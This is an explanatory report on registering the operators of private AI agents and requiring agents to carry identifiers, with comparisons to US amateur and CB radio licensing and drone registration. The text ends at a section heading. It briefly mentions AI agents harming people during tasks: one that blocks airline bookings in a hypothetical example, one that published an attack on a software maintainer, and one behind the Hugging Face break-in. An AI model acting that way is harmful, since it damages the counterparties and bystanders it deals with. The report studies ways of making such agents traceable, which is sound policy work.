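# Registration and Identification of Privately Operated AI Agents

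## What it means to register an operator or identify an agent

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. The person or organisation that sets an agent running, and on whose behalf it acts, is its operator. Private individuals can now be operators. Some subscribe to a finished service from a provider, meaning a company that supplies the model or the agent, and others run a self-hosted agent on a computer they own or rent. These agents send messages, spend money and publish text with little supervision, and the people on the receiving end often cannot tell who is responsible. Two remedies come up again and again: making operators register, and making agents carry identifiers. (The vocabulary varies. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, call the operator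 the "user" and the company that serves the agent the "deployer", while lawyers tend to call the operator the "principal".)

In an ordinary case, a woman asks her agent to get her to a wedding in Lisbon for under 300 euros. The agent gets the date from the invitation in her email, compares fares on several airlines' websites, fills in a booking form and pays with her card. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, similarly describes an agent as software that takes a job in plain English and then does the finding, booking or buying. The airline is the agent's counterparty, meaning any person, website or other agent it deals with.

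Suppose the agent, looking for a lower fare, reserves and drops seats thousands of times over a weekend, until other customers cannot book. Tracing would be easy if the agent had paid, because the airline would have a passenger's name and a card number. But agents can do a good deal without paying or giving a name, including sending an email, submitting a web form and even publishing an attack on a software maintainer, which has happened.

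### Four duties

Talk of "registering AI agents" runs together four duties that the law can impose separately.

Registering an operator means entering a person's name and contact details in an official or private register, without testing their competence. Registering a machine or program means recording details of the thing itself, such as a drone's serial number or an agent's maker and version. A licence is permission to operate that an authority grants on conditions, such as passing an examination, and can withdraw. Identification requires an agent to show an identifier when it acts. The identifier is a code, attached to the agent or to what it sends, that lets others tell it from other agents.

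Most of these already exist for cars. The driving licence belongs to the person and remains valid if the car is sold. The vehicle register describes the car, and the number plate is an identifier that everyone on the road can see, whoever is driving. Remote ID, a rough equivalent of the plate, is a rule that requires most drones in the United States to broadcast an identifier and their position while flying.

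Schemes for agents differ in which of these duties they include. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where anyone dealing with an agent could look up its developer, how it runs, its declared capabilities and its compliance certificates. That is a register of programs and, as described there, has no entry for the person running the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent puts a cryptographic signature on every request it sends to a website. This identifier proves that the request came from OpenAI's product, but the website cannot tell from the signature alone which OpenAI customer the agent is acting for. Licensing is discussed mostly for risky work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine regulators licensing the deployment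 of agents in cybersecurity, finance or medicine, and point out that such licences would be useless unless a client could tie the agent it was dealing with to a licence holder.

### From an act to a person

An investigator tracing the dropped reservations to the woman in the example has to connect the act to an identifier, the identifier to one agent instance, the instance to its operator, and the operator to a legal person (a human being or a company) whom a court or regulator can reach. Any of these four connections can fail. If they all hold, the result is what Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity", a tie between everything an AI system does and some human.

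**Act to identifier.** The airline may never receive an identifier. Loosemore notes that some agents running on a provider's computers sign their traffic, but others work inside the customer's own browser session and may look exactly like the customer. Evidence on how often this happens is thin. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a finding from the security vendor Arkose Labs that, in 97.7% of the AI agent sessions the company judged legitimate, the website received no verified information about the agent or the person it was acting for. Arkose sells products for this problem and classified the sessions itself, so the figure is a rough sign at best, but it suggests that most agents are undeclared and that most of those are legitimate.

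**Identifier to instance.** An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user and history; Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, treat it as roughly one chat session. Many existing identifiers cover more than one instance. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, discussed how loosely a widely used login standard separates a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. If the airline's logs show only the name of a travel program, the entries could refer to anyone who uses that program. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for identifiers that can distinguish otherwise identical copies.

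Even a fine-grained code can mislead. An attacker can alter it in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. In the last case, a ticket tout's agent could reserve seats under another person's code, and that person would be blamed. *IDs for AI Systems* cautions that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation, because innocent people may lack the money or expertise to show that the identity system was at fault.

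**Instance to operator.** When a provider runs the model, it usually has an account on file, but the airline still cannot trace the agent to its operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that each side has only part of the evidence. The airline sees the reservations but not the account behind them, while the provider sees the account and the calls to its model but not what the agent did on the airline's website. The provider also cannot quickly use an outside complaint to find one session among a great many. The paper's real example is the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in a test it was running. Nobody could tell whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected.

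Self-hosting makes this worse, but how much worse depends on where the model runs. Many people who run the agent program at home still send each step to a provider's model, and the provider logs those calls against an account. There is no provider log only if the operator also runs the model, which she can do with an open-weight model because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the maker's involvement. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing method. If the operator rents the computer, the rental company may know who she is, but if she uses her own computer at home, there is no such third party.

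An operator's account may not identify the legal person behind it, because it may carry a false name or a stolen payment card. Even accurate details may lead to someone the law cannot usefully pursue. Arbel and colleagues note that the operator may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or hard to find. They add that anyone who risks liability for an agent, whether careful or criminal, has a reason to prefer that its acts be hard to trace.

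Human attackers also use these gaps to hide, and Chocron and colleagues concede that investigators can already close them, one incident at a time, with platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they argue that agents will produce incidents faster than anyone can investigate them this way. *IDs for AI Systems* similarly concludes that identifiers would save the police time in a hypothetical case of an agent making scam calls, but would not necessarily allow an investigation that was impossible before. The argument for a general duty therefore depends a good deal on how common harmful incidents become, and on how many of them come from operators who would comply.

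### One operator, thousands of agents

A person needs only one lasting entry in a register, but an agent can copy itself, hand part of a job to sub-agents and shut them down when they finish. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the wifi. They also report that the maker of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for a complex task. If a million people each gave such a model one complex task a day, a register of operators would hold a million entries and change slowly, while a register of agent instances could gain up to 100 million entries a day, nearly all for software that had stopped running by the evening. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want a system that works for agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as those that last 20 years.

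Thousands of operators may run the same program, so a register of programs would be much smaller, but an entry in it would not identify any particular operator.

One solution is to link the identifiers. In the scam-call case, each sub-agent's identifier leads back to that of the agent that created it, so the police can trace the chain to a user. *IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges that these links are easy to break, since a user who copies the text of an old session into a new one starts a new chain. Still, the numbers involved favour registering the operator once and issuing short-lived identifiers under that entry, and they are a strong argument against requiring every agent instance to have its own entry in an official register.

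### What the rules are for

Casper and colleagues describe three functions of identifiers: letting a counterparty check what it is dealing with, attributing an act afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions or does harm. Rules for older technologies add another purpose, warning and teaching the people who use them. The four duties differ greatly in how well they serve each of these purposes.

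Finding the person responsible for an agent requires both an identifier and a record that ties it to a name. A register of operators alone would give the airline a million names and no way to tell which one was responsible. The record need not be public. Hadfield and colleagues propose a pseudonymous identifier, a code that does not name the operator but that an authorised body can link to one. They compare it to a licence plate, which means little to other drivers but can be traced to the owner. For this purpose, a licence adds only the name and address that the applicant gave.

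A register of operators is enough for warning and educating them, even without agent identifiers, because a regulator can write to everyone on it about a new danger. An examination teaches operators more but places a greater burden on everyone who takes it. Reaching the one operator whose agent is currently misbehaving requires tracing, although the provider can pass on the message without giving the affected company the operator's name. Warning operators deserves more attention than it gets, since many of the harms in question are accidents. One of Chocron and colleagues' examples is a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's system. Most people would presumably switch such an agent off if somebody told them about the problem.

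A counterparty that wants to refuse unknown agents needs an identifier when it deals with one, but often does not need a name. Under the plan that Hadfield and colleagues describe, it could ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask the registry for more information before, say, a large transfer of money. It mostly wants to see a delegation, a verifiable statement that a given person has authorised a given agent to do stated things. Flanagan observes that a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily learning who granted it. Registering programs also helps if the entry records security tests. But a website can refuse only the agents that declare themselves or that it detects.

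How a harmful agent can be stopped depends on who controls it. The airline can block the agent from its own site, but the agent could still cause trouble on another airline's site. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, several companies can report it to the provider, which can shut it down. If the agent and model run on the woman's own computer, somebody has to reach her to stop them. The software would keep running even if her licence were withdrawn.

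Little is known about how well these measures work in practice. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage, with problems of cost, tampering and circumvention unresolved.

Nearly every proposal faces two objections. The privacy objection is that identifiers could let companies and governments link the tasks a person's agent does across many websites, including a job search she is hiding from her employer or an illness she is managing. The open-source objection is that people who run freely available software for themselves have no provider to issue an identifier, so a strict rule may shut them out of ordinary services, while anyone with bad intentions can remove the identifier.

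Governments have already put duties of this sort on private users of other technologies: radio amateurs, citizens band radio users, drone pilots, and people posting on South Korean websites. Four points allow a comparison between those cases and the schemes for agents, Estonia's register of agent codes among them:

- who bears the duty, whether the operator, the manufacturer or provider, or the website;
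- what the operator gains by complying, such as access to something otherwise closed;
- who can detect a breach, and from what distance;
- what follows a breach, from a warning letter to a fine or a refusal of service.

The outcome to compare them with is the compliance rate, the share of people bound by a rule who follow it. This rate is hard to calculate when nobody knows how many people the rule binds, which is likely to be the case from the start for agents running on home computers.

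## Amateur radio licences and the abandoned citizens band licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates private use of radio in the United States, has run two licences for people who transmit as a pastime. Radio amateurs pass an examination and give a call sign when they transmit. Users of citizens band (CB) radio, a short-range voice service for the general public, only had to send in a form and, for most of the licence's existence, a fee. About 735,000 people still hold the amateur licence. The FCC abolished the CB licence in 1983, a few years after a craze in which it received as many as a million applications a month. A register of people who run AI agents would be more like the CB licence, since it would require a name and address but no examination.

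### What an amateur has to do

The current US rules are in the eCFR's *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service*. The FCC grants each person only one licence, which covers any amateur transmitter that person controls. Anyone who passes the examination can apply, except representatives of foreign governments. Three licence classes are open to newcomers, and the higher ones carry wider privileges, including more frequencies. The FCC no longer grants licences in two older classes, but existing holders keep theirs.

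The American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association for amateur radio, counts active licences from the FCC's public files. The table combines the examination rules with ARRL's figures for 10 April 2026, which cover only licences held by individuals (*FCC License Counts*, 2026).

| Class | Written examination | Active licences |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions, 26 correct to pass | 361,436 |
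| General | the Technician paper, plus 35 questions, 26 correct to pass | 184,911 |
| Amateur Extra | both papers above, plus 50 questions, 37 correct to pass | 157,889 |
| Advanced | closed to new applicants | 26,748 |
| Novice | closed to new applicants | 4,320 |
| All classes | | 735,304 |

The total has changed little in recent years. ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) reported 755,430 licensees at the end of 2018, about 3% more than in April 2026, and 31,576 new licences in 2018. The small decline may be partly due to how licences are counted. According to the statistics site *Amateur Radio Data*, the FCC's files list some licences as active after their expiry date, so totals depend on which records each count excludes.

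The FCC leaves licence exams to volunteer amateur radio operators. At least three examiners, all licensed and aged 18 or over, supervise each session and mark the papers. They cannot examine their own relatives, and nobody who has ever had an amateur licence revoked or suspended can serve. They may recover their expenses but cannot charge for their time. An approved organisation coordinates the sessions, checks the paperwork and sends the results to the FCC, which can order a licence holder to retake the test and cancel the licence if they fail or do not attend. The coordinating organisations must publish a pool of questions at least ten times as long as the paper. A Technician candidate can therefore study every possible question beforehand, and can pass with nine wrong answers.

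An amateur licence normally lasts ten years. The eCFR fee schedule lists a $35 fee for a new licence, a renewal or a "vanity" call sign chosen by the holder. ARRL's *FCC Application Fee* states that the fee took effect on 19 April 2022 and that moving up a class or changing an address is free. Over ten years, the licence fee works out to $3.50 a year, which is unlikely to deter many people.

Each licence comes with a unique call sign, which the station must transmit at the end of every communication and at least every ten minutes during one. Part 97 forbids unidentified signals and the use of someone else's call sign. If the person at the controls holds a higher class of licence than the station's owner, they must add their own call sign to the owner's. With some exceptions, amateurs also may not encode messages to obscure their meaning, so anyone who tunes in can follow the conversation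 and identify who is transmitting.

Anyone can look up a call sign in the FCC's licence database and find the licensee's name. Licensees must keep a correct name, postal address and email address on file, and the FCC can revoke or suspend a licence if its messages to the licensee bounce because the email address was wrong. The database is open enough that *Amateur Radio Data* tabulates licensees' first names, which raises a privacy problem common to public registers. In the terms used earlier for agents, an amateur call sign connects an act to an operator and the operator to a legal person in one public lookup, provided the operator transmits the right call sign.

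Part 97 also covers stations that run unattended. Every transmitting station needs a "control operator", a licensed person responsible for what it sends. The FCC presumes that this person is the station's owner unless the station's records show otherwise, and if they are different people, they are equally responsible. The control operator can leave the controls only for certain kinds of station, such as beacons and the repeaters that relay other people's signals. An FCC regional director who finds such a station transmitting improperly can order its automatic operation to stop, and the owner cannot resume it without permission. The control operator of a repeater is not accountable for rule-breaking messages that it relays inadvertently. No equivalent rules exist for an AI agent that somebody leaves running at home, and Part 97's rules for unattended stations might be a better starting point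 than its licence examination.

### From a stray signal to a warning

Enforcement usually begins with other amateurs. A shortwave signal can carry across a continent, so a listener at home in Ohio may hear a station in Oregon, note its call sign, frequency and time, and look up whether the operator's licence class permits that frequency. A station that gives no call sign takes much more work to identify, because somebody has to take bearings with directional antennas and then go near enough to find the transmitter.

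Listeners can send what they hear to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*, which operates under a formal agreement with the FCC. Reports must include the frequency, date, time, call sign and a description of the incident, along with the reporter's name, call sign and telephone number. ARRL also trains and vets volunteers to monitor the bands and collect evidence. The FCC proposed the programme after closing several regional offices and cutting its field staff, so the volunteers partly make up for the lost inspectors.

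The usual response is a letter called an Advisory Notice, which ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) describes as an attempt to settle a problem informally before the FCC intervenes. AK9R (2025), an amateur writing on a mailing list under his call sign, points out that these notices have no legal force. Flagrant cases go to the FCC, which gives them priority over complaints that arrive through its website.

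The FCC itself may also start with a letter. This Week in Amateur Radio's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions* reports one that the agency issued on 29 September 2025 to a licensee in Naples, Florida, whom it also accused of refusing an inspection. The agency can then propose a fine and later impose it.

Delaying a licence renewal is a less expensive way for the agency to enforce its rules, but it works only on people who want to keep a licence. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) describes an applicant in Quakertown, Pennsylvania, who had no operating privileges after complaints delayed his renewal.

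The programme is small. ARRL's *New Volunteer Monitor Program is Up and Running* counted 165 active monitors in March 2020, who logged roughly 4,300 hours, or about 26 hours each. In January 2021 they logged 4,439 hours and the coordinator sent 11 notices, about one for every 400 hours. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) gives a total of 6,221 hours for October 2021, a record at the time, and mentions one case referred to the FCC. The monthly total had fallen to 3,775 hours by June 2022 (This Week in Amateur Radio, 2022). ARRL still publishes the reports, now in its magazine *QST*, and also lists a summary for January 2026.

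Many of the notices go to licensed operators who exceed their privileges. This Week in Amateur Radio's *Volunteer Monitor Program Cautions Against Operating Beyond License Privileges* (2022) singles out Technicians using FT8, a digital mode in which computers exchange short messages, on the 20-metre and 40-metre bands. Technicians may not transmit on 20 metres at all. AK9R found the same breach in the programme's report for July 2025, so three years of notices had not ended it. This counts against the examination, because the Technician paper specifically covers what Technicians are allowed to do. Monitors also report very small breaches. After a contest in March 2021, the coordinator wrote to 21 operators in 14 states whose signals had spilled slightly below the lower edge of a voice band.

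These people were easy to catch because they identified themselves. FT8 messages normally carry call signs, and a contest entrant has to give one to score. The notices therefore overrepresent honest operators who have made a mistake. Someone who transmits without a call sign may do far more harm and never receive a letter, and so might an AI agent without an identifier. Still, the arrangement seems to work fairly well for warning people about accidental violations. A volunteer spots the problem, the register supplies an address, and the operator has a chance to fix it before a government agency becomes involved.

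Agents would be much harder for volunteers to monitor than radio amateurs are. Any amateur can listen to another's transmissions, but an agent's requests to a website are normally encrypted, so only the website and perhaps the agent's provider can read them. A volunteer programme for agents would have to rely on complaints from the companies and people they deal with.

### The Idaho wildfire case

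The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) against Jason Frawley of Lewiston, Idaho, documents a serious case of radio interference almost from start to finish. In July 2021 the US Forest Service and the Idaho Department of Lands were using 151.145 MHz, a public safety frequency, to direct aircraft against a 1,000-acre wildfire near Elk River. Over two days a man calling himself "comm tech" broke in to warn of hazards at a radio repeater site, and mentioned that he was at the Elk River airstrip. On the afternoon of 18 July the fire operations section chief left the fire, drove to the airstrip, found Frawley and told him to stop.

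Four days later a Forest Service agent interviewed Frawley, who admitted transmitting on the frequency without a licence for it. ARRL's *FCC Proposes Record $34,000 Fine for Alleged Interference and Unauthorized Transmissions* (2022) notes that Frawley held an Extra-class amateur licence and owned a communications company with several licences of its own.

The Forest Service complained to the FCC, which proposed a $34,000 fine on 8 June 2022. The FCC used standard amounts of $10,000 a day for operating without authorisation and $7,000 a day for interference, and counted two days of each.

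Frawley replied a month later that he had transmitted six times, not eight as the FCC had found, and for less than a minute in total. He said that he had meant to help, had a good record and could not afford the fine. The FCC rejected every argument for a lower figure. It had calculated the fine by the day, so the number of transmissions made no difference. The firefighters could not use the frequency while he was speaking. It held that interference is "willful" if a person knowingly does the act, whatever the motive. The FCC conceded that his finances alone might have justified a reduction, but said the danger to firefighters outweighed them. It also held that it did not have to warn him before imposing the fine.

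The commissioners adopted the order on 26 December 2024, with one dissent, and released it on 3 January 2025, nearly three and a half years after the fire. Radio World's *Ham Operator Must Pay in First Responder Interference Case* found no clear reason for the two and a half years between the proposed and final fines. Frawley had 30 days to pay, after which the FCC could refer the debt to the Justice Department for collection.

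Frawley's licence had little to do with any of this. Passing the hardest amateur examination did not keep him off the firefighters' frequency. The section chief found him by driving to the place he had named, without needing a call sign or a database. The two main legal prohibitions, on transmitting without authorisation and on wilful interference, apply to everyone, licensed or not. The licence may have hurt him slightly at the end, since the FCC questioned whether a licensee who deliberately uses a frequency reserved for another service should ever get a discount for good behaviour. Above all, the case depended on a victim with the authority and staff to investigate, which a small business whose website was overwhelmed by somebody's agent would lack.

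### Transmitting without a licence

The 735,304 active licences cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, because they cover only people who complied, some of whom may never transmit, and don't indicate how many others transmit illegally. Cheap imported handsets make that number particularly hard to estimate, because buyers do not have to show a licence and signals on the frequencies these handsets use often travel only a few miles, so there may be no monitor within range.

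The available evidence consists of individual cases. *This Week in Amateur Radio* described a man in Indian Hills, California, who received a notice for transmitting during a high-altitude balloon flight more than a year after the FCC had cancelled his licence. ARRL's *July Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* mentions a licensed operator in Acworth, Georgia, who received a notice for failing to identify himself properly and for talking repeatedly with unlicensed stations. The law firm Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which a Virginia sheriff's office and the FCC traced interference with the county's emergency radio system to a handheld radio, and the FCC issued a notice of unlicensed operation. It is unclear how representative these cases are. Estimating a rate would require surveying handset buyers, or recording a random sample of transmissions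 in several places and checking the stations against the database. The volunteers' monitoring hours are not such a sample, because they choose where to listen and follow up complaints.

### The citizens band boom

The FCC issued its first CB licences in 1947, according to the encyclopedia entry *Citizens Band (CB) Radio*, but the service that became a craze dates from 1958. The FCC intended it for practical messages. An early article in Time described typical users as a doctor keeping in touch with his office from his car, a taxi fleet and a farm wife calling her husband in a distant field. When the article appeared, just over 350,000 people held licences and 10,000 applications were arriving each month. Many people were using the service to chat, and Time was already contrasting them with skilled amateur radio operators.

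Idle chat broke the rules, so a large share of users were offenders even if they had a licence. In 1975 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FCC was adapting by opening nearly all the channels to conversations between different stations, setting one aside for making contact, and tightening its rules on antennas. The FCC had also cut the licence fee, which the GAO thought should encourage some unlicensed operators to get a licence. The FCC would rely on voluntary compliance to limit hobby use and in general would not monitor hobby conversations.

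The same report includes two requests to Congress that suggest how badly enforcement was going. The FCC wanted the power to fine unlicensed operators itself, without relying on a criminal prosecution, and a federal law against killing, assaulting or intimidating its staff.

The number of users then grew rapidly. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, admitted in a newspaper article that the agency had been "taken by surprise". Quello (1976), in *C B Radio*, reported 38,611 licences issued in 1958 and 1,530,824 new licensees in 1975, about forty times as many. In 1976 applications were arriving at around 600,000 a month. Bradley (1976), in *Citizens Band Radio Digest*, gives a roughly consistent average of about half a million a month for the first half of that year. A June 1977 records form in the National Archives (1977) gives a rate of 1,000,000 a month, which is more than the number of licensed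 amateurs in the country today.

Estimates of how many people used CB vary with what the source counted. Quello thought some 12 million people were operating legally in 1976. AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977) estimated that 20 million sets were in use by 1977. The difference between these figures does not measure unlicensed use because, according to Bradley, one licence could cover up to 15 transmitters without special justification, and most licensees had a base station and at least one or two mobile sets.

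The only direct estimate of evasion is second-hand. In *Licenses*, a post on a radio hobbyists' forum, trentbob recalls that around the time the licence ended, the FCC thought 10% of CB operators had never bothered to get one. The post cites no document and does not explain how the FCC arrived at the number. If the figure is right, evasion was not widespread and cannot have been the main reason for dropping the licence. But the FCC had mostly stopped listening to CB and would have had trouble measuring evasion, so the figure deserves little weight.

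The fee fell to almost nothing during the boom. A contributor to the forum thread *CB License* remembers getting his first set for Christmas 1976, when the price of a licence had dropped from $20 to $4. His licence arrived about five weeks after he applied, and a month or so later the FCC returned his $4 because it had abolished the fee. This is one man's memory from decades later, but the GAO confirms that the fee had been cut by 1975. From 1976 a buyer could also use a temporary permit while waiting for the licence. The FCC had made compliance cheap and nearly immediate, and a CB licence was by then in effect an entry in a register.

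In 1983 the FCC ended individual CB licences. Congress had allowed this the year before in a law that, as trentbob recalls, also introduced volunteer examiners for amateur radio. Amateurs therefore took over part of the FCC's work at almost the same time as CB users stopped having to apply for licences. The FCC gave everyone in the country permission to use CB, subject to the operating rules, and stopped keeping a list of users.

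### Why one licence lasted

The effort of getting a licence cannot alone explain why the CB licence failed and the amateur licence survived, because the amateur licence takes more effort. An amateur has to study, find an examination session and pay $35, while a CB user in 1977 filled in a form. The examination may have helped the amateur system indirectly by turning away casual users before they start. People who only wanted to talk from a car could buy a CB set, and later a mobile phone. Without those alternatives, some of them would presumably have used the amateur bands unlicensed, so the amateur system may look more orderly than it would if it had to serve everybody.

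The number of applications is a better explanation, at least for the crisis of 1976 and 1977. A million a month is nearly 50,000 every working day, all on paper, whereas the 31,576 new amateur licences in 2018 averaged about 2,600 a month. But the surge was largely over when the FCC dropped the CB licence. Trentbob puts the number issued by then at about 55,000 a month, which a large agency could surely have processed. The FCC could no longer show much benefit from processing them, however, since it examined nobody and made little attempt to use the register for enforcement. The register would have been worth keeping if people had used it to trace or warn operators. A modern computer system could easily handle a million entries a month, so capacity is a weak argument against registering the operators of AI agents. The more serious question is what anybody would do with the entries.

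The chance of being caught was low in both services, and fear of a fine can hardly be why most amateurs give their call signs. ARRL's coordinator sent 11 notices in January 2021, about one for every 67,000 of today's amateur licences. Fines are rarer still, even where Congress has made them a priority. A special statute exposes unlicensed broadcasters to penalties of more than $2.4 million, but in the 2025 fiscal year the FCC issued six final fines and ten proposed ones against them and settled with three more operators.

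Transmitting on CB without a licence was a crime, but in 1975 the FCC could not fine unlicensed operators itself, so punishing one required a prosecution in court. Registering could therefore make a person easier to punish, because licensees had given the government an address and had a licence to lose. This gave people a reason not to register. A scheme for AI agents could easily repeat the problem by fining registered operators for incorrect entries while having no practical way to reach unregistered ones.

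The licences also differed in what they gave their holders. An amateur without a call sign has trouble talking to other amateurs. Part 97 generally limits amateurs to exchanging messages with other amateur stations, contest rules and log books require call signs, and a licensee who keeps talking to unlicensed stations may get a notice, as the man in Acworth did. Amateurs therefore have some reason to check each other. A higher class of licence also brings more frequencies, which gives amateurs a reason to stay in good standing. A CB radio worked as soon as the buyer switched it on, and strangers answered to "handles", nicknames users chose for themselves. A CB licence did not give access to anyone or anything that an unlicensed user could not reach, and because a household's sets could share a call sign, even a correct one did not necessarily identify the speaker.

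Community norms surely matter too, though they are hard to separate from the other factors. Amateurs examine newcomers, listen for breaches and sometimes commend good behaviour. AK9R mentions one operator whom the programme recognised for explaining antennas to new licensees. CB culture, as the encyclopedia entry describes it, included warning other drivers about police speed traps, a habit unlikely to encourage voluntary compliance. But people willing to study for a radio examination are unusual to begin with, and the examination may select cooperative people more than it makes people cooperative. Some amateurs also behave badly. The batch of notices that included the Acworth case had another about threats over the air.

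Amateur radio and citizens band (CB) are only two services, and they differed in nearly every respect, so nobody can isolate one reason why the amateur licence lasted and the CB licence did not. The evidence best fits the view that a licence lasts when the people its holder deals with ask for it. For AI agents, that would mean websites, banks and other agents refusing those without an identifier, or at least treating them worse. An official register that none of these parties consulted would be closer to the CB licence, however low the fee.

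The FCC still controls some radio equipment at the factory. Under Part 97, it will not certify a power amplifier for amateur use that boosts signals between 26 and 28 MHz, a range that includes the citizens band at 27 MHz, or that a buyer could easily modify to do so. This puts the duty on a few manufacturers and importers instead of millions of users. An amateur who builds an amplifier for their own station is exempt.

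## Drone registration in the United States

A consumer drone, like a CB radio, works almost as soon as it is unpacked, and most buyers have never dealt with its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In late 2015, the FAA expected people to start flying tens of thousands of new drones over the holidays. It could not identify these people, and they might not know the most basic safety rules. The FAA's existing aircraft register took applications on paper. Over about three months, the agency wrote a rule creating an online register for small drones. Owners fill in a short form and take no test, so this register is probably the closest American precedent for a register of people who run AI agents.

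### What the rule requires

The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft*, published on 16 December 2015, covers drones that weigh more than 250 grams (0.55 pounds) and less than 55 pounds. Owners must give their name, physical and mailing addresses, and email address, according to the law firm Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Issues Interim Final Rule Establishing Registration Process for Small Unmanned Aircraft*. They must also read a summary of the operating guidelines and pay $5, although the FAA waived the fee until 20 January 2016. Registration lasts three years. Owners must mark the registration number on the drone. At first they could put it inside the battery compartment, but in February 2019 the FAA moved to require it on the outside.

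The FAA gives people who fly only for fun one registration number to put on every drone they own, but commercial operators must register and pay for each drone separately. Ten drones therefore count as one entry in the register if they belong to a hobbyist and ten if they belong to a surveying firm. In the terms used earlier for agents, the FAA registers the operator for recreational flying and the machine for commercial flying, which makes its totals hard to interpret.

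### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, who flew model aircraft from his home in the Washington, D.C., area, did not want to register and sued the FAA. Congress had passed an act in 2012 stating that the agency "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". On 19 May 2017, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* that the registration rule violated this prohibition.

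The FAA had argued that it was only applying an old requirement that all aircraft be on its register. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the court rejected this argument because the rule brought new requirements, fees and penalties, so the court considered it a new regulatory scheme. The FAA also argued that registration served the 2012 act's purpose of improving aviation safety. Judge Brett Kavanaugh replied that Congress could repeal its prohibition, but until then, "we must follow the statute as written".

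The court struck down the rule only for model aircraft, so commercial operators still had to register. The ruling rested on the wording of one statute and sets no general limit on registering hobbyists. Congress then restored the whole rule in a defence bill that became law in December 2017, about seven months after the decision. Rupprecht Law, the site of a lawyer who took part in the challenge, quotes the provision, which took effect the same day. Soon afterwards the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the register had reached one million drones, 878,000 of them belonging to hobbyists.

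### Where the figure of 200,000 comes from

In 2018 Congress ordered a review of the register by the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises government agencies. A five-member panel and its staff interviewed more than 40 people and delivered their report in May 2020. The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) contains the agency's reply, with NAPA's report attached.

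NAPA counted 1,117,900 recreational and 441,709 commercial registrations on 10 March 2020. It describes the total as more than 1.5 million people, which cannot be right, because the commercial figure counts aircraft. It also estimated that owners had failed to register as many as 200,000 drones. No office at the FAA tracked how many drones went unregistered. The agency told Congress in 2021 that it measured compliance by counting registrations every week, since each one is an act of compliance. Calculating a compliance rate would also require the number of drones or owners that the rule covers, which this count does not include.

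NAPA based its estimate on an FAA forecast that there were 40% more recreational drones than recreational registrations, then divided up the difference using percentages also from the FAA.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Recreational registrations, one per owner | 1,100,000 |
| Recreational drones in excess of that number (40%) | 440,000 |
| Extra drones belonging to registered owners (half of the excess) | 220,000 |
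| Drones belonging to unregistered owners (a quarter to half of the excess) | 110,000 to 220,000 |

On these figures, 7% to 14% of the 1.54 million recreational drones belonged to people who had not registered. NAPA reports 5% to 12% because it divides by all 1.94 million drones, including commercial ones.

A hobbyist can legally use one registration number on several drones, so the ratio of 1.1 million registrations to 1.54 million drones (71%) is not the share of owners who comply. Correcting for this requires knowing how many drones a registered owner typically has, and NAPA's figures imply an average of only 1.2.

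That average looks low. In the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, recreational registrants who called themselves drone operators owned 1.6 aircraft on average, and those who called themselves model aircraft operators owned 13.8. At 1.6 each, the 1.1 million registered owners would have had 1.76 million aircraft, which is more than NAPA's estimate of the entire recreational fleet and would leave no unregistered drones. But the survey also counted aircraft under 250 grams, which recreational flyers don't have to register and which made up nearly half of the aircraft the drone operators flew. Only 26% of the invited recreational registrants replied, and keen flyers with several aircraft may have been more likely to reply. A small change in the average could reduce NAPA's estimate of unregistered drones to zero or double it.

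The other inputs are no more reliable. The FAA based its 40% estimate on reports by a trade association, a market research firm and the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which surveyed its own members. Manufacturers keep the number of drones they sell confidential. While NAPA was finishing its report, the FAA lowered the estimate to 34%, which would give roughly 94,000 to 187,000 unregistered drones by the same method.

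The FAA also assumed that every commercial operator complies. NAPA doubted this because the FAA had estimated sales of more than 600,000 commercial drones for 2016 alone, but only about 400,000 were registered in February 2020. However, NAPA took the sales figure from the December 2015 rule, so it must have been a forecast and may have been inaccurate.

### A fleet of unknown size

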